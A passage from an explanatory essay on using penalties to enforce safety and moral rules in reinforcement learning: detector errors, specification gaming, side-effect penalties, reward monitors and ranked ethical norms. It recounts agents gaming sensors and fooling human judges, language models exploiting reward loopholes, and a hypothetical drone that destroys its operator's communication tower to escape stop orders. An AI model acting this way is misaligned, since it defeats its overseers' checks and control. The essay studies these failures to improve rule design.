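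A shield with fixed rules often made glucose control worse. It responded to high glucose with large insulin doses, which pushed glucose too low, and then recommended food, which pushed it up again. The predictive shield could only adjust the probabilities of actions the agent already proposed, and it barely helped the algorithm that had failed in training.

Kwon and colleagues prove that if the model rarely overestimates glucose by more than a set margin, any action the shield permits is unlikely to take the patient below 70. The shield they tested is less strict. It lowers the probability of risky actions without ruling them out, and it pauses its predictions when glucose is between 60 and 80 because it tended to overreact to noise there. In that range, which includes the 70 limit, the patient depends on the original policy. The researchers add that an unannounced meal or acute stress could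 make the predictions wrong.

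## What goes wrong when the forbidden outcome is badly described?

The theorems about penalties all take the set of forbidden states as given. In practice, somebody has to write a detector for those states, and the agent learns to avoid whatever sets the detector off. The detector may miss violations or flag harmless events. Even with a perfect detector, the rule may forbid one harmful act but not an equally bad substitute.

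### Missed violations

Suppose again that a person stands in the restricted cell on one run in ten, and that the rule is to avoid hitting them. The penalty has to exceed 16.7 to keep the delivery robot off the shortcut, so a penalty of 20 is enough if the detector catches every collision. If it catches only 60% of them, the robot loses an average of 0.6 × 20 = 12 per collision, and the shortcut is the best policy again. The penalty then has to exceed 16.7/0.6, or about 27.9.

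A self-adjusting multiplier doesn't solve this, because it responds only to detected collisions. With a budget of 1%, training can settle at a point where the robot hits somebody in 1.67% of runs but the detector registers a collision in only 1%.

If a detector misses violations at random and the designer knows it catches 60% of them, the designer can correct for the misses by dividing the penalty by 0.6 or multiplying the budget by 0.6. But misses often follow a pattern that an agent can learn. Suppose a camera covers 60% of the cell's width. When the designer tests it with drives that cross at random places, it catches 60% of them. A robot trained against this camera can learn to cross on the uncovered side, where no penalty is large enough because the detection rate is 0.

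*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of programs that judge robot behaviour, describes the same weakness in a statistical method for detecting failures. The method's guarantee holds for a frozen policy but weakens for a policy trained against the detector. The survey suggests also scoring each version of the policy with a separate panel of verifiers, because a policy that had only learned to satisfy its training verifier would fail the panel.

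Human judges can also be fooled. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 surprising results, recounts a 2017 experiment in which people watched a screen and judged whether a robotic claw was holding an object. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only looked like it was holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

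A standard model that learns costs from human preferences may also underestimate the expected cost when most runs have low costs and a few have very high ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) points out that the policy may then appear to satisfy a constraint during training while breaking it.

### False alarms

Under the original rule, entering the cell is itself the violation. Suppose the detector also fires on 5% of harmless moves, but never while the robot stands still. The permitted route has eight moves, so with a penalty of 20 the false alarms lower its value from 6.98 to 0.25. With a penalty above 20.7, the best policy is to stand still.

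| Detector | Penalties that keep the robot on the permitted route |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Above 1.67 |
| Catches 60% of entries | Above 2.79 |
| Fires on 5% of harmless moves | 2.1 to 20.7 |
| Both faults | 4.3 to 20.7 |

Some designers accept false alarms on purpose. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) has a language model write detectors for simulated robots, with instructions that the detectors flag 10% to 30% of safe samples as unsafe. On a block-pushing task, one draft flagged 40%, and the researchers sent it back as too conservative. The next draft counted the robot as unsafe within 0.45 metres of a hazard or 0.6 metres of a pillar. Even a cautious detector can miss some of the recorded violations.

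Moving a detector's threshold usually reduces either false alarms or missed violations and increases the other. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a simulated car with penalties for running red lights, violating pedestrian crossings and stopping without reason. At first, the car stopped too early. When the designers lowered the thresholds, it learned to break the rules without incurring any penalty.

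False alarms do less damage when the real danger is easy to recognise. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), language-model agents worked out the rules of small gridworlds from warnings. A false-alarm rate of 50% did not change their final score when the danger was a particular button, but a rate of 10% cut the score from 43 to 35 when the danger was pushing a box into a position it could never leave.

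A rule can also be too broad for the task. *Trajectory First* (2025) greatly increased the collision penalties for a robot that had to press a button. An existing algorithm, Domino, then produced policies that never touched the object and had returns near zero.

### The edge of a permitted zone

A rule against entering a zone depends on a map of that zone, and a penalty for entering gives the agent no reason to stay well clear of it. If the shortest route runs along the edge, the best policy follows that route, and a small error in the map can lead the agent into the zone.

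*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* measured this with its simulated robot arm. The arm trained among pillars with a radius of 3 cm, but its policy received no information about their size. Hao, the paper's author, then tested the arm among thicker pillars. The last two columns give the share of runs in which the arm reached its goal without a collision.

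| Penalties in training | Closest approach | 3 cm pillars | 5.5 cm pillars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, 0.2 per step | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 9.5% |
| Collision, 5 per step | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 8.8% |
| Collision, 10 per step | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 18.0% |
| Collision, 0.2 per step, plus a penalty for being within 8 cm | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 89.4% |

Making the collision penalty 25 times larger had almost no effect on the margin, and making it 50 times larger helped in only a few of the ten training runs. Penalising closeness worked in all 30 runs, though it made the path about 19% longer. The resulting margin has a fixed width, so it protects only against map errors up to roughly that size. The experiment covers one simulated task, and Hao didn't try varying the pillar size during training, which is another common remedy.

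Checking the robot's position only at each time step creates another gap. Suppose a restricted strip is 0.6 metres wide, and the robot moves 1 metre between checks. If it crosses at a random moment, a check finds it inside the strip 60% of the time, so a penalty of 20 again averages 12 per crossing. At twice the speed, the average falls to 6. The robot therefore has an incentive to cross faster, and it can avoid the penalty entirely if it can time its approach. Checking the whole line between successive positions closes most of this gap.

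Somebody may also push the robot into the zone. If the detector fires even when the robot is pushed, the penalty gives the robot a reason to avoid crowded places, but it also punishes good moves. If the designer exempts pushes, the robot may gain by letting itself be pushed.

Traffic simulations have the same problem with collisions. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) penalises only the driver at fault, or both drivers when neither car is clearly behind the other. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a driving benchmark, never counts a collision against a car that is stationary at the moment of contact. As written, that rule would excuse a car that stops suddenly in front of a truck. However, the benchmark always counts contact with vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians, against the car.

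### Recognising harm to others

A collision detector with a good average detection rate can still be much worse at recognising some people than others. Suppose it catches 95% of collisions with standing adults but only 20% of those with crouching children. If each detected collision carries a penalty of 20, the expected penalty is 19 for hitting an adult and 4 for hitting a child. When somebody is in the restricted cell on one run in ten, the best policy avoids the cell only if the expected penalty for a collision is above 16.7. It therefore keeps out if that person is always an adult but drives through if that person is always a child.

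The list of protected things may also be too short. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) gives its agents penalties for hitting another vehicle, hitting the road border and crossing the line at a red light. The collision penalties sensibly grow with speed, so a crash at 20 metres per second is penalised three times as heavily as one at almost zero speed. But an agent trained only on these penalties would receive no penalty for hitting a person lying in the road.

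Contact detectors also miss indirect harm. The detector in the Push task of *CRAX*, for example, ignores whatever the pushed block hits. With a similar detector, a delivery robot could push a trolley into somebody without penalty. It could also park in front of a fire exit without penalty, because the harm might come hours after the run has ended.

Harm by omission is even harder to describe. If the robot drives past somebody who has collapsed, it touches nobody, so no contact detector fires. *RLVP* advises designers to penalise specific actions and never a lack of progress, because an agent can avoid every "unproductive step" by taking no steps. Designers can recast some omissions as actions, such as driving past a person on the floor without raising the alarm, but they must think of the situation in advance and have a detector that recognises it. The robot might also learn to avoid corridors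 where it could meet anybody, which *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) calls norm avoidance.

### When the agent finds a substitute

A penalty lowers the score of the action it describes. The agent then takes the highest-scoring action left, which may be just as harmful. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because it doesn't apply to the substitute.

At a conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a hypothetical drone that earned points for destroying missile sites if a human operator approved. When the operator refused, the drone killed the operator. After it learned that killing the operator lost points, it destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to give it orders. The penalty covered killing the operator but not other ways of blocking the operator's orders.

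No such test took place. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) quotes the Air Force's denial and Hamilton's correction that he "mis-spoke" and had described a thought experiment from outside the military. Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*, rated the claim false. The story is a good example of a badly worded rule, though it is not evidence of what a trained drone would do. The designer wanted the drone to obey an order to stop, but the penalty covered only one way of preventing that order.

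Real agents have found substitutes in simpler settings. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built a small gridworld with four patches of dirt, a bin and a sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty. The robot can carry dirt to the bin, one load at a time, or cover a patch with a rug. When trained to maximize the sensor's count, it covered two patches and took no dirt to the bin.

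Osei then penalised covering dirt. With that penalty alone, the robot could still have satisfied the sensor by picking up dirt and never delivering it, so Osei also penalised ending a run with a load still in hand. The new policy covered no dirt and delivered two of the four loads.

Osei concludes that the penalties eliminated the gaming, but the final run still had a reported total cost of 1. Since the robot covered nothing, it must have finished the run holding undelivered dirt, which is one of the two exploits. The penalties also don't account for all of the improvement, because half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning.

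The study's most useful result is that, in every run, the sensor's gain equals the number of real deliveries plus the number of penalised events. The number of penalised events is therefore exactly the amount by which the sensor overcounts deliveries. This works because Osei built the world and could list every way to fool the sensor. In a real kitchen, the robot could find ways that the designer hadn't listed, such as pushing dirt under the fridge.

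Penalties in larger systems have had loopholes too. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports that a public driving benchmark changed its scoring formula because agents scored better by stopping early than by continuing and risking more infractions. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports that language models exploited loopholes in rules in experiments that varied penalties up to twentyfold.

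Dharna and colleagues describe an older case in which two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek on an endless plain. The hiders learned to grab a wall and run away forever, so the researchers enclosed the play area and penalised agents for leaving it. The hiders later found that they could exploit a flaw in the simulated physics to push the seekers' ramps out through the walls. They were not penalised for this because the penalty applied only when agents left the area, not when ramps did.

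In another case from the collection, teams in the game StarCraft II left the area where they controlled their units. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought well for them. The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in AI no longer intervened, which meant they didn't have to find a penalty that covered every way of handing over control.

Google DeepMind (2020) had already collected around 60 examples of such behaviour, which it calls specification gaming. The collection shows what can happen but not how often, because people record the surprising cases. Trained policies also leave some loopholes unused. Hao's robot arm could have avoided the pillars by passing over them, but no trained policy did so, even without a penalty for height, apparently because the low route earned more reward.

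### Penalising side effects in general

Nobody can list everything a robot might damage or block, so researchers have tried to penalise large changes to the world without naming each one. One method, relative reachability, penalises an agent for making states harder to reach. Breaking a vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, whereas opening a door has little effect on which states the agent can reach, because it can close the door again.

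Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, explain a later version called attainable utility preservation. The designer picks several auxiliary goals that have nothing to do with the task. For each action, the algorithm asks how much the agent's ability to achieve those goals would differ from what it would be after doing nothing:

penalty = λ × (sum of absolute changes in the goals' values) / (sum of their values after doing nothing)

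Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, worth 5, 4 and 1 if the robot does nothing, and λ is 10. Knocking over a vase makes the second goal impossible, so the values become 5, 0 and 1, and the penalty is 10 × 4/10 = 4. Stepping around the vase changes them to 4.8, 4 and 1.1, for a penalty of 0.3. The designer doesn't need to write a rule about vases, but breaking the vase carries a penalty only if at least one of the goals depends on it.

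The formula penalizes gains as well as losses, which discourages the agent from acquiring abilities it doesn't need but can also discourage it from preventing damage. If the vase is already falling and only the robot can catch it, doing nothing leaves values of 5, 0 and 1. Catching it restores the second value to 4, so the penalty is 10 × 4/6 = 6.7, which is more than the penalty for breaking it. Measuring change against inaction therefore makes the agent more likely to allow harm it could prevent.

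Overman and Bayati list three limits of the original method: it needs the best achievable value for every auxiliary goal, it gives no principled way to choose λ, and it guarantees nothing about how often harm occurs. Their method replaces the goals with scores from any set of evaluators and adjusts λ after each observed loss, much as a multiplier method does. They prove that the long-run average loss stays within a chosen limit, whatever situations arise, as long as a cautious enough setting prevents losses. But this guarantee covers only the losses the algorithm observes. If it detects only 60% of them, a limit of 3% on detected losses allows a true rate of 5%.

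Other current work relies on hand-made descriptions of the world. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) trains agents to change one chosen variable and penalises changes in all the others from their values at the start of the run. The designer has to supply the variables and their weights. If the weights are equal, breaking a vase can incur the same penalty as moving a chair.

Side effects remain common. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading language models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs. Such changes also occurred in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal, where checking only the result would have missed them. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) links such problems to earlier research on reachability and reversibility, but designers still have no ready-made, general penalty for side effects.

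### Generating penalties from a formal rule

Some rules depend on what happened earlier. For example, a detector can't enforce "keep out of the cell until somebody unlocks it" from the robot's position alone. Temporal logic expresses such rules as formulas, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, November 2025) presents a way to turn these formulas into rewards automatically.

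Their program, called a reward monitor, runs alongside the agent and does the following on each move:

1. A labelling function reads the state and gives each basic statement, such as "the robot is outside the restricted cell", a value from 0 to 1.
2. The monitor updates its memory. For "always" it keeps the lowest value so far, and for "eventually" it keeps the highest.
3. It gives a reward in proportion to how well the run satisfies the formula so far.
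4. If the run has broken a safety rule, the monitor replaces all further rewards with a fixed number, which is zero or negative.

The monitor's memory becomes part of the agent's state, as the remaining budget does in *Sauté RL*. The graded values provide a signal before a violation. When the agent balances a pole, for example, the value for "balanced" falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the pole leans towards its limit.

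For the delivery robot, replacing all rewards after a violation with 0 would make the shortcut worth 0 and leave the permitted route at 6.98, so the designer wouldn't need to look for a threshold penalty. But like the fixed penalty in *Sauté RL*, this gives the robot no reason to avoid further violations, and if every move has a negative reward, the robot can escape those negative rewards by breaking the rule.

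Adalat and Belardinelli prove that the monitor's output always matches the value of the formula, so using it removes the errors people make when they translate a rule into a reward by hand. But the agents didn't always learn better. The tests included three small worlds designed for safety research. The results are average task completion over all of training.

| Task | Hand-written reward | Graded monitor |
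|---|---|---|
| Island Navigation | 96.8% | 76.7% |
| Conveyor Belt | 61.0% | 28.7% |
| Sokoban | 50.2% | 53.2% |

Part of the reason may be that the monitors used only information available to the agent, while hand-written rewards sometimes use more.

The proof covers the translation from formula to reward, but not the labelling function, which somebody still has to write. If that function fails to recognise a crouching child, the formula "never hit a person" still evaluates to true when the robot hits the child. The monitor also can't add a rule that the designer left out. In Hamilton's story, "never kill the operator" remains true while the drone destroys the tower.

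*RLVP* warns that if designers use a learned judge to fill such gaps, the agent may learn to fool it. The paper uses hand-written penalties and describes automatically finding what to penalise as an open problem.

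## Is a penalty an adequate form for a moral prohibition?

An older objection to penalties applies even if the detector works perfectly and the rule covers exactly what its designer meant. If entering the restricted cell carries a penalty of 5, the delivery robot does best to enter whenever that gains it more than 5. People don't usually intend a moral prohibition, such as the one against running somebody over, to give way when the gain is large enough.

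### A price or a prohibition?

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished two places that a moral rule can have in somebody's decisions. It can be part of the person's goal, which is then to bring about as few violations as possible. Or it can be a side constraint, which limits what the person may do in pursuit of any goal. The difference matters when one violation would prevent several others. Suppose an official could calm a murderous mob by punishing a man she knows to be innocent. If her goal is to minimise violations, she should punish him. A side constraint forbids it, even though the mob will then kill several people. (Nozick left open whether a constraint gives way when the alternative is a catastrophe.)

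A penalty makes the rule part of the agent's goal. The agent adds penalties to its other gains and losses, so it will commit one violation now to avoid two on the next move. Discounting also makes later violations count for less. At a discount factor of γ = 0.95, two violations 14 moves from now count for 2 × 0.95¹⁴ = 0.98 of a violation today. If the violation is hitting a person, the agent would therefore rather hit two people then than one person now. A larger penalty doesn't change these preferences, because it multiplies both sides of the comparison.

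The standard evidence that people can treat a fine as a price comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini followed ten centres where some parents collected their children late, so a teacher had to wait. After four weeks, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels for parents who came more than ten minutes late. Late pick-ups roughly doubled at those centres and stayed high after they dropped the fine. One reading is that parents had felt obliged to be on time, and now thought of lateness as a service they could buy.

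That mechanism doesn't carry over to a reinforcement-learning agent. The parents had a sense of obligation that the fine could displace, and the delivery robot has none. Raising its penalty can't raise the discounted risk of the optimal policy, because any riskier policy that scored best at the higher penalty would have beaten the less risky one by even more at the lower penalty. For parents and agents alike, though, a penalty that is too small doesn't deter those who gain enough from the act.

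Defenders of penalties can reply that the threshold theorems deal with this. Where the theorems hold, a penalty above the threshold gives an optimal policy that never breaks the rule and so behaves the same as one under a prohibition. But a prohibition is meant to hold whatever the gain, and a fixed penalty does not. The delivery robot's threshold is 1.67 for a parcel worth 10 and rises in proportion to the parcel's value, so a robot with a penalty of 5 keeps out of the cell for that parcel but not for one worth 40. A side constraint would not need revising when parcels become more valuable. If the designer knows the largest reward on offer and sets the penalty accordingly, the person in the cell is as safe as under a prohibition, provided nobody later changes the rewards without checking the penalty.

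The reply fails when the act only carries a chance of harm. With any finite penalty, a large enough reward can then outweigh the risk, and refusing all risk is no better. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, give the example of a self-driving car whose highest priority is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some chance of one, so the car stays in the garage. Nozick saw the same difficulty for people, since his theory needs a limit on how small a probability of harm can be and still violate someone's rights.

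One compromise is to forbid any single action whose risk exceeds a fixed level. This keeps the form of a constraint, but many small permitted risks can add up to a large one, as happens with loosened shields. Somebody also still has to choose the level.

### What crash rate does a driving reward allow?

If other rewards can outweigh a penalty, one can calculate how much reward it takes. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) does this for published reward functions by comparing three outcomes: the car reaches its destination, drives well until it crashes halfway, or never leaves its parking space. Nearly everybody would rank arriving first, staying parked second and crashing last.

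Let p be the share of trips that succeed. Driving and staying parked are equally good when

return of staying parked = p × return of arriving + (1 − p) × return of crashing

At that point the car makes p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash. The trip with the crash covers half the distance, so the car travels

[p/(1 − p) + 0.5] × length of the trip

from one crash to the next. If it crashes less often than that, driving scores higher than parking.

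For example, suppose a 10 km trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0, and a trip with a crash totals −20. Then p is 2/3, and a car that crashes every 25 km does as well as a parked one. To require 100,000 km between crashes, a designer would have to set the total for the crash trip to about −100,000, which is 10,000 times the reward for arriving and far larger than most people would guess.

Knox and colleagues could estimate these returns for nine reward functions published between 2017 and 2020. Under seven of them, the crash scored higher than staying parked. This can happen when a car earns reward along the way. If it earns 1 per kilometre and loses 3 for a crash, it still ends with 2 after crashing halfway through a 10 km trip, so a car that crashed this way on every trip would outscore a parked one.

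The other two rewards rank the crash below parking, but under them driving still scores higher than parking at very high crash rates. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated a crash rate for drunk US drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying that age group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37. Under the most cautious of the nine rewards, driving still scores higher than parking at about 2,000 times that estimate, or some 74,000 times the age group's overall rate.

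The human crash rates are rough estimates. One of the nine rewards came from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say that it should not be judged by the standards of real roads. They also left out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. The calculation concerns the rewards, not the cars trained on them. If careful driving takes hardly any longer than reckless driving, the optimal policy drives carefully even with a small crash penalty. The calculated rate is the point at which the car would do better to stop driving, and one would want a reward to be strict at that point.

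Knox and colleagues argue that the reward defines the task, so the crash penalty shouldn't depend on how well the current policy drives. A low penalty could still help early in training, because an untrained policy that is penalized heavily for every crash may learn never to move. They suggest writing down the true penalty first, then starting training with a smaller one and raising it to the true value as the driving improves.

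Some later designs, such as the speed-dependent collision penalty in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, distinguish severe crashes from mild ones. The tolerable crash rate still depends on how the penalty compares with the reward for finishing a trip, and finding it would require repeating the calculation.

### Ranking ethics above the task

Some researchers try to prevent task reward from outweighing ethical violations by ranking the objectives, so that task reward only determines the choice between policies that are equally good ethically. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) starts with two separate rewards, an individual one for the task and an ethical one. In its example, an agent on its way to work finds garbage blocking its path. Throwing the garbage aside is quick but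 may hurt another agent, while carrying it to a bin takes longer.

They also argue that prohibitions are only part of ethics. Some acts, such as charity, are good without being obligatory, and a rule that only lists what is forbidden gives no reason to do them. Their ethical agent must always respect the norms and act in the most praiseworthy way possible. They assume the agent can behave this way and leave open which moral theory to encode.

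Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, adapts their definitions to a single ethical reward that is negative for each violation and zero otherwise:

- A policy is ethical if, from every state, no other policy has a higher expected ethical return.
- An ethical policy is ethical-optimal if, from every state, no other ethical policy has a higher expected task return.

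According to a theorem by Rodriguez-Soto's group, which Neufeld restates, if an ethical policy exists, there is a weight w for which every policy that maximises

task return + w × ethical return

is ethical-optimal. An algorithm called convex hull value iteration can find such a weight by working out which policies are best at which weights.

The delivery robot receives an ethical reward of −1 each time it enters the restricted cell, so the weight on that reward must exceed the threshold penalty given earlier. That threshold is 2.39 if the robot can turn back in the doorway, because the definition covers every state. The guarantee is useful because an algorithm finds the weight, but the trained agent still maximises a single sum from which each violation subtracts a fixed amount.

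The definition of "ethical" also guarantees less than the word implies. If every available policy sometimes breaks the rule, the one with the fewest discounted violations counts as ethical. If parking is the only way to avoid all risk, only policies that keep the car parked count as ethical.

Neufeld's own contribution is a way to determine which actions to penalise. Legal and moral rules come with definitions and exceptions. For example, a driver may not proceed at a red light, and turning right counts as proceeding, but a driver may turn right on red if it is safe. Neufeld's method, norm-guided reinforcement learning, gives such rules to a theorem prover, a program that derives logical conclusions. Whenever the prover derives that the agent's action is forbidden, the agent receives a fixed penalty.

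Neufeld proves that the size of this punishment doesn't affect which policies are ethical. Changing it from −1 to −100 multiplies every ethical return by 100 and leaves their order unchanged. The size does matter when the agent adds the two returns, because the punishment is multiplied by the weight, so a smaller punishment needs a larger weight.

A lexicographic ordering does get rid of the number. In each state, the agent first keeps the actions with the highest ethical value, then chooses the one among them with the highest task value. At the start, the delivery robot's shortcut has an ethical value of −0.95, while the permitted route and staying put both have 0. The robot therefore discards the shortcut, however valuable the parcel, and picks the permitted route, which has a task value of 6.98, compared with 0 for staying put. Of these methods, this one comes closest to Nozick's side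 constraint, though it still counts violations and discounts later ones.

This method, however, depends on exact ties in ethical value. If the robot's learned estimate for the permitted route is −0.001 instead of 0, the robot will stay put forever. Designers can let it keep every action within some margin of the best ethical value, but they must then choose a number again, the size of the margin.

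Neufeld tested both approaches on a miniature version of Pac-Man with one ghost on a 5-by-3 grid. The norm forbids eating the ghost, which adds 200 points. The weighted sum and the lexicographic ordering led to the same policy, so they share a row below. In the last two rows, a supervisor program also blocked forbidden actions during the test.

| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
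|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the norm | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Trained with the norm | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Trained without the norm, supervised | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Trained with the norm, supervised | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

Even with ethics ranked first, the trained agent ate a ghost in about one game in seven. Blocking forbidden actions prevented nearly all violations, but it ruined the play of an agent that hadn't learned the norm. Training the agent with the norm and then blocking violations worked best on every measure, except for a single accidental violation.

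### Several norms at once

A designer who imposes more than one norm also has to rank them. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) presents an algorithm that computes the smallest penalties that enforce a given ranking. It proves that every optimal policy under those penalties respects the ranking.

The test case is a merchant who gathers wood and ore and sells them at a market. The more important norm is to reach the market before sunset, and the less important one is to avoid areas with bandits. Every route to the market passes through one such area. With only the norm about bandits, the merchant circles near home until time runs out. With both norms, it crosses the unavoidable area but avoids a second one, even though the route through the second has more to gather.

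The computed penalty is 15.5 for missing the market and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, even though reaching the market is the more important norm. This is probably because the merchant already earns reward at the market and needs little extra reason to go there. A penalty's size depends on how tempting the violation is, so one can't tell from the penalties which rules the designer considered most important.

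The algorithm took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory for these two norms on a small map. For larger problems, Neufeld and colleagues (2026) search for the penalties instead of computing them. They also relax the ranking. A policy's score is its task result, as a share of the maximum, plus its compliance score for each norm, with the compliance scores multiplied by b for lower-ranked norms and b² for higher-ranked ones. A larger b brings this closer to a strict ranking. With b at 10, a higher-ranked norm counts ten times as much as a lower-ranked one and a hundred times as much as the task.

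They tried this on a larger Pac-Man maze with two ghosts, testing 100 settings of the penalties for each set of norms. When the only norm was not to eat ghosts, the best penalty was 1,637, about eight times the 200 points a ghost is worth. Agents trained without the norm ate about 3.7 ghosts per game. Agents trained with a penalty found this way ate fewer than 0.01 on average, and the score fell from about 1,490 to between 839 and 869.

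When two norms conflicted, a higher b led to slightly fewer violations of the top norm and many more of the other. A small b looks sensible in that case, and it would let the car leave the garage. The relaxed ranking makes the trade-off between duties easier to see and discuss, but b still sets how much more one duty may be violated to reduce violations of another.

### Duties that begin when another is broken

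Some duties, which philosophers call contrary-to-duty obligations, apply only after somebody has broken another duty. For example, you shouldn't damage a parked car, but if you do, you should leave a note. A plain prohibition doesn't specify what to do after a violation, because it only describes the world in which nobody breaks it.

Suppose the delivery robot must keep out of the restricted cell but must sound its horn if it goes in anyway. At the doorway it can wait, go in with the horn on, or go in silently. Under Neufeld's 2022 method, the duty to wait makes both ways of going in forbidden, and both get the same penalty. A robot that goes in anyway therefore has no reason to sound its horn. Neufeld acknowledges the problem and suggests graded penalties.

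Graded penalties can work, but each one must exceed its own threshold. Suppose the penalty for entering is 1, which is too small to keep the robot out, and stopping to sound the horn takes one extra move. The shortcut is worth 7.62 in silence and 7.20 with the horn. The robot will use the horn only if staying silent adds a penalty of more than about 0.48. Raising the penalty for entering would not make the robot use the horn, because it incurs that penalty either way.

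Rewarding the horn instead would be worse, because the robot would then break the rule in order to make amends for it. A penalty of 2 for entering normally keeps the robot out, but adding a reward of 1 for sounding the horn after entering raises the shortcut's value to 7.15, above the permitted route's 6.98.

Rewards for good behaviour can backfire even when the agent has only one duty. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) works through a case in which the merchant may not cut wood and earns a reward r on every move that doesn't break this rule. At γ = 0.9, the merchant will cut wood unless r exceeds 103. But if r is above 60, it does better to stay among the bandits, collecting r until its injuries end the run. No value of r prevents both. A penalty for each violation has its faults as a moral form, but it gives the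 agent no reason to linger where the rule doesn't apply, and any penalty above 103 works in this example.

The 2025 merchant study includes a duty of this kind. The merchant should avoid dangerous areas, but if bandits attack, it must hand over its goods. The computed penalties were 2.9 for entering a dangerous area and 67.7 for failing to hand over the goods. The merchant gave up its goods in the area it was forced to cross and avoided the next dangerous area. In the 2026 Pac-Man experiments, one set of norms required the agent to eat a ghost early in the game, forbade eating ghosts, and required it to lose a turn after each one it ate. Agents trained with PPO skipped that pause only about three times in 1,000 games. So agents can learn such duties, as long as the designer thinks of each one in advance and gives it a separate penalty.

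### Making a rule inapplicable

Exceptions create a different problem, because an agent can bring one about and then do what the norm would otherwise forbid. Suppose a tram must keep to the speed limit unless it is running late. It could wait at a stop to pick up more passengers, fall behind schedule, and then speed legally. Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues (2025) call this norm avoidance in *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning*, and Alcaraz's 2026 thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, develops the idea. In one version of Pac-Man, the agent may eat an orange ghost only in self-defence, when the ghost is right next to it. Since eating ghosts earns points, the agent benefits from walking up to orange ghosts.

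A larger penalty can't stop an agent from speeding after a deliberate delay, because the detector correctly registers no violation. It can even encourage the delay, since a higher fine makes speeding on time less attractive but leaves speeding after the delay as attractive as before.

Using an exception isn't always wrong. A car may drive on the pavement if an obstacle blocks the road and there is no other way through. The thesis accepts two excuses. Something other than the agent caused the exception, and the agent has no compliant way to reach its goal. Or the agent caused it while pursuing another legitimate goal that it couldn't have reached otherwise. (Taken literally, the formal definition demands both excuses at once, but the thesis's own examples accept either.)

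The agent counts as responsible for an exception if another available action would have made that exception less likely. The thesis builds this into three lexicographic orderings:

- Lex puts open violations first, then breaches of norms that the agent itself made inapplicable, then reward.
- Lex-C adds two steps before reward: reaching the goals, and complying even with norms that don't currently apply.
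- Lex-O works like Lex-C, but excuses the agent if it caused the exception on a compliant path to another goal.

The thesis then compares them with an agent that only maximises reward, on six small examples.

| Example | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, road blocked, no detour | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Car, road blocked, longer detour available | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
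| Home uses too little shared energy so that it may buy from the grid | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| Home does the same, but gives the energy it saves to neighbours | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Tram delays itself so that it may speed | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| Tram waits at a busy stop, and could shorten the next stop instead of speeding | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |

Lex-C and Lex-O differ mainly in whether a home that was generous to its neighbours may then buy from the grid. The thesis treats this as acceptable and recommends Lex-C to readers who disagree. The perfect score therefore reflects a moral judgement as well as a better algorithm.

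These examples are tiny and deterministic, and the tests and remedies come from the same work. The designer also has to label which transitions reach a goal and which make a norm inapplicable, which would be difficult in a real city. As the thesis points out, two agents could still get around the method by triggering exceptions for each other. The most useful idea is probably tracking who caused an exception, since an ordinary penalty discards that information.

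### Who sets the number, and who answers for it?

At present, whoever is training the agent usually sets the size of the penalty. Knox and colleagues asked research teams how they had designed their driving rewards. All eight that answered had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the learned policy looked satisfactory. That is a reasonable way to get a car round a simulated track, but it means nobody chose the crash rates calculated above, which were by-products of making the training work.

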